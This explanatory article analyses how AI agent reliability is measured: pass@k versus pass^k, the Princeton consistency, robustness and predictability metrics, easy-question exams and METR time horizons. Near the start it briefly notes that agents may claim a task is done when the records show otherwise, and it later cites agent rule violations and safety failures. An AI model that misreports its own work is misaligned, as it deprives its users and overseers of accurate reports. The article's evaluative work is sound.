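Tries often aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. The table shows both measures for the two robots used earlier to explain consistency. Each robot completes 80% of its jobs.

| | Average success, % | pass@4, % | pass^4, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails with glass | 80 | 80 | 80 |
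| Fails at random | 80 | 99.8 | 41 |

The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 shows how much of an agent's failure comes from inconsistency. For an agent with average success p, pass^4 can be anywhere from p⁴ to p, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks.

A larger k makes the test stricter. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that checks the records an agent leaves behind, rather than the agent's own account, to see whether it succeeds twenty times in a row. If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do this only 12% of the time, and it would need to succeed 96.6% of the time to have an even chance.

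### Twelve measurements of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues splits its four properties of reliability into twelve metrics.

| Property | Metric | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across five runs of a task |
| | Action mix | How often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in each run |
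| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with and without tool errors |
| | Environment | Success with and without changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | Success with original and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
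| | Brier score | Squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | Severity of the violations |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have a good average.

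The Princeton group tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

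Over those two years, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In late November 2026, the group's public dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, showed the same findings and still referred to 24 months of model development.

Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The kitchen robot might open drawers, pick up knives and place them in the rack on every run, but sometimes try to place a knife before picking one up.

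Calibration, one part of predictability, has improved. Recent models, especially the Claude models, state confidence closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks need watching. Identifying those tasks requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successes than on failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

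### Faults and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well as without the faults, but many had more trouble with paraphrased instructions. The group calls this pattern counterintuitive, since a broken tool is a real obstacle and "end my plan" means the same as "cancel my subscription". The newest models generally handled paraphrases slightly better than earlier ones.

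A likely reason is that a fault usually produces an error message, which prompts the agent to try again. If every attempt had the same 20% chance of failing, three in a row would fail less than 1% of the time. An agent that misunderstands a paraphrase gets no such warning and carries on as if nothing were wrong, much like the robot model that failed when the stove was called a "hot plate".

The two tests may also differ in difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues say that the faults and format changes they tested cover only some of what agents meet in practice. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning slightly.

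The wording metric could also miss some sensitivity. It divides average success on paraphrased tasks by average success on the originals and caps the result at 1. If paraphrasing made ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the agent would still get a perfect score.

### A score that can fall as an agent improves

Let p̂ be the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

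(2p̂ − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score.

Suppose an old robot always completes 20 of 100 chores and never completes the other 80. A new one always completes 60, including those 20, and completes each of the other 40 half the time. The new robot is at least as good at every chore, but its outcome consistency is 0.6, while the old robot's is 1. Pass^5 rises from 20% to about 61%, because it counts only success in all five attempts.

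This may partly explain why smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also fail the hard tasks every time, which counts as consistent. Newer agents may therefore be more dependable on GAIA even though their outcome consistency there is flat. The gap between pass@k and pass^k, which the group reports for every model, is better evidence of inconsistency, although it can also widen when an agent starts to solve tasks it used to fail every time.

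Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks, so a single task moves the success rate by almost four points. The dashboard reports that the same agent's scores vary substantially between the two benchmarks, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge. When the Princeton group removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so grading errors can't explain those weaknesses.

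Newer models still fail often on untidy work. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, has 100 everyday tasks with short requests and workspaces full of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that agents running on leading models fail to complete about four tasks in ten. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* counts 53,100 runs across 12 models, with GPT-6 Astra in first place, and reports inconsistent results and safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. These results come from one moment, so they can't show whether consistency is improving.

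### Easy questions in families of four

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on questions so easy that a good model should never fail them. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The 544 prompts, which use text or pictures, form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations.

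The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and got at least one variant right in every family of prompts. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly, their average score fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. If a model answers each variant once and is right 98% of the time, independent errors would leave it with all four right in 92.2% of families, almost exactly the best score. At 96% accuracy, the figure would be 84.9%. The stricter score therefore mostly restates a small error rate as the chance of getting a whole family right, which matters to anyone who needs every answer to be correct. The close match with independent errors also indicates that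 the errors aren't concentrated in a few families the model can't handle at all. If the score instead required four correct answers to each variant, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would score 61%. A result of 85.8% would then mean that models tend to fail the same prompts repeatedly.

On this test, more able models were also more consistent. The gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding every time ranged from 80.1 points for the least reliable model to 7.6 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

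Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

The exam tests single answers rather than agents, and Kelly and colleagues left out tools and scaffolds so that the results would reflect only the model. The results are still relevant to any agent that works from pictures, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text and symbols. A robot that miscounts the mugs on a counter may leave one behind even if it plans well.

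### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

The most cited evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

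Two models with the same 50% time horizon can differ greatly in consistency. On tasks of that length, one model might complete half of the tasks every time and never complete the rest, which gives it a pass^4 (the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task) of 50%. The other might have an even chance on each attempt at every task, which gives it a pass^4 of about 6%.

METR has also published horizons at 80% success. The table gives its estimates for three models, including the GPT-5 figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

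| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, grew about a hundredfold in three years, so agents have become far more dependable on tasks of any given length. But from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 it grew only two and a half times while the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, as the consistency explanation predicts. If the November models' 50% horizons are 5 to 14 times their 80% horizons, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to roughly two to five hours at 80%.

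The change in the ratio may not be real. METR used an older set of tasks for GPT-5. Cotra, who works at METR, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the ratio would be about 5, the same as GPT-5's. Cotra explains that the set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long these would take a person. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated by early 2026, so METR needed longer tasks.

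These estimates are even less useful near 100%. METR assumes that the logarithm of a model's odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of the task's length. Extending that line to 99% success gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 9 seconds for Opus 4.6. A line fitted to the whole range of tasks probably gives almost no information about success rates that high, since Opus 4.6 is the newer model and is unlikely to be less dependable on very short tasks.

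The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

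Equal multiples of a time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

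### Whether the results conflict

METR's trend and the Princeton findings can both be right. As models improve, they become dependable on short tasks and start to succeed sometimes on long ones. People then give them the longer tasks, where they are inconsistent. Failures on the same half-hour job would become rarer, but a user who always gave an agent the hardest job it could sometimes do might see no change. METR and the Princeton group also used different tasks, and the 27-hour result comes from models newer than most or all of those in the Princeton study.

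Different thresholds can't explain every gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at the same 80% success threshold. Horizons projected from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but a gap that large probably reflects how much messier real work is.

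METR's own results on less tidy work are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks because no program can check the answer, so if the training explanation is right, progress on them should be slower.

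Which measure matters to a user also depends on whether somebody can check the result. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent four times and keep a version that passes. If the tries are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, which is its pass@4. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. A customer-service agent that issues refunds has no such review, so pass^k matters more for it.

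An agent could do some of this checking itself, by retrying or asking for help when unsure, if it were more confident about its successes than its failures. This property, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks.
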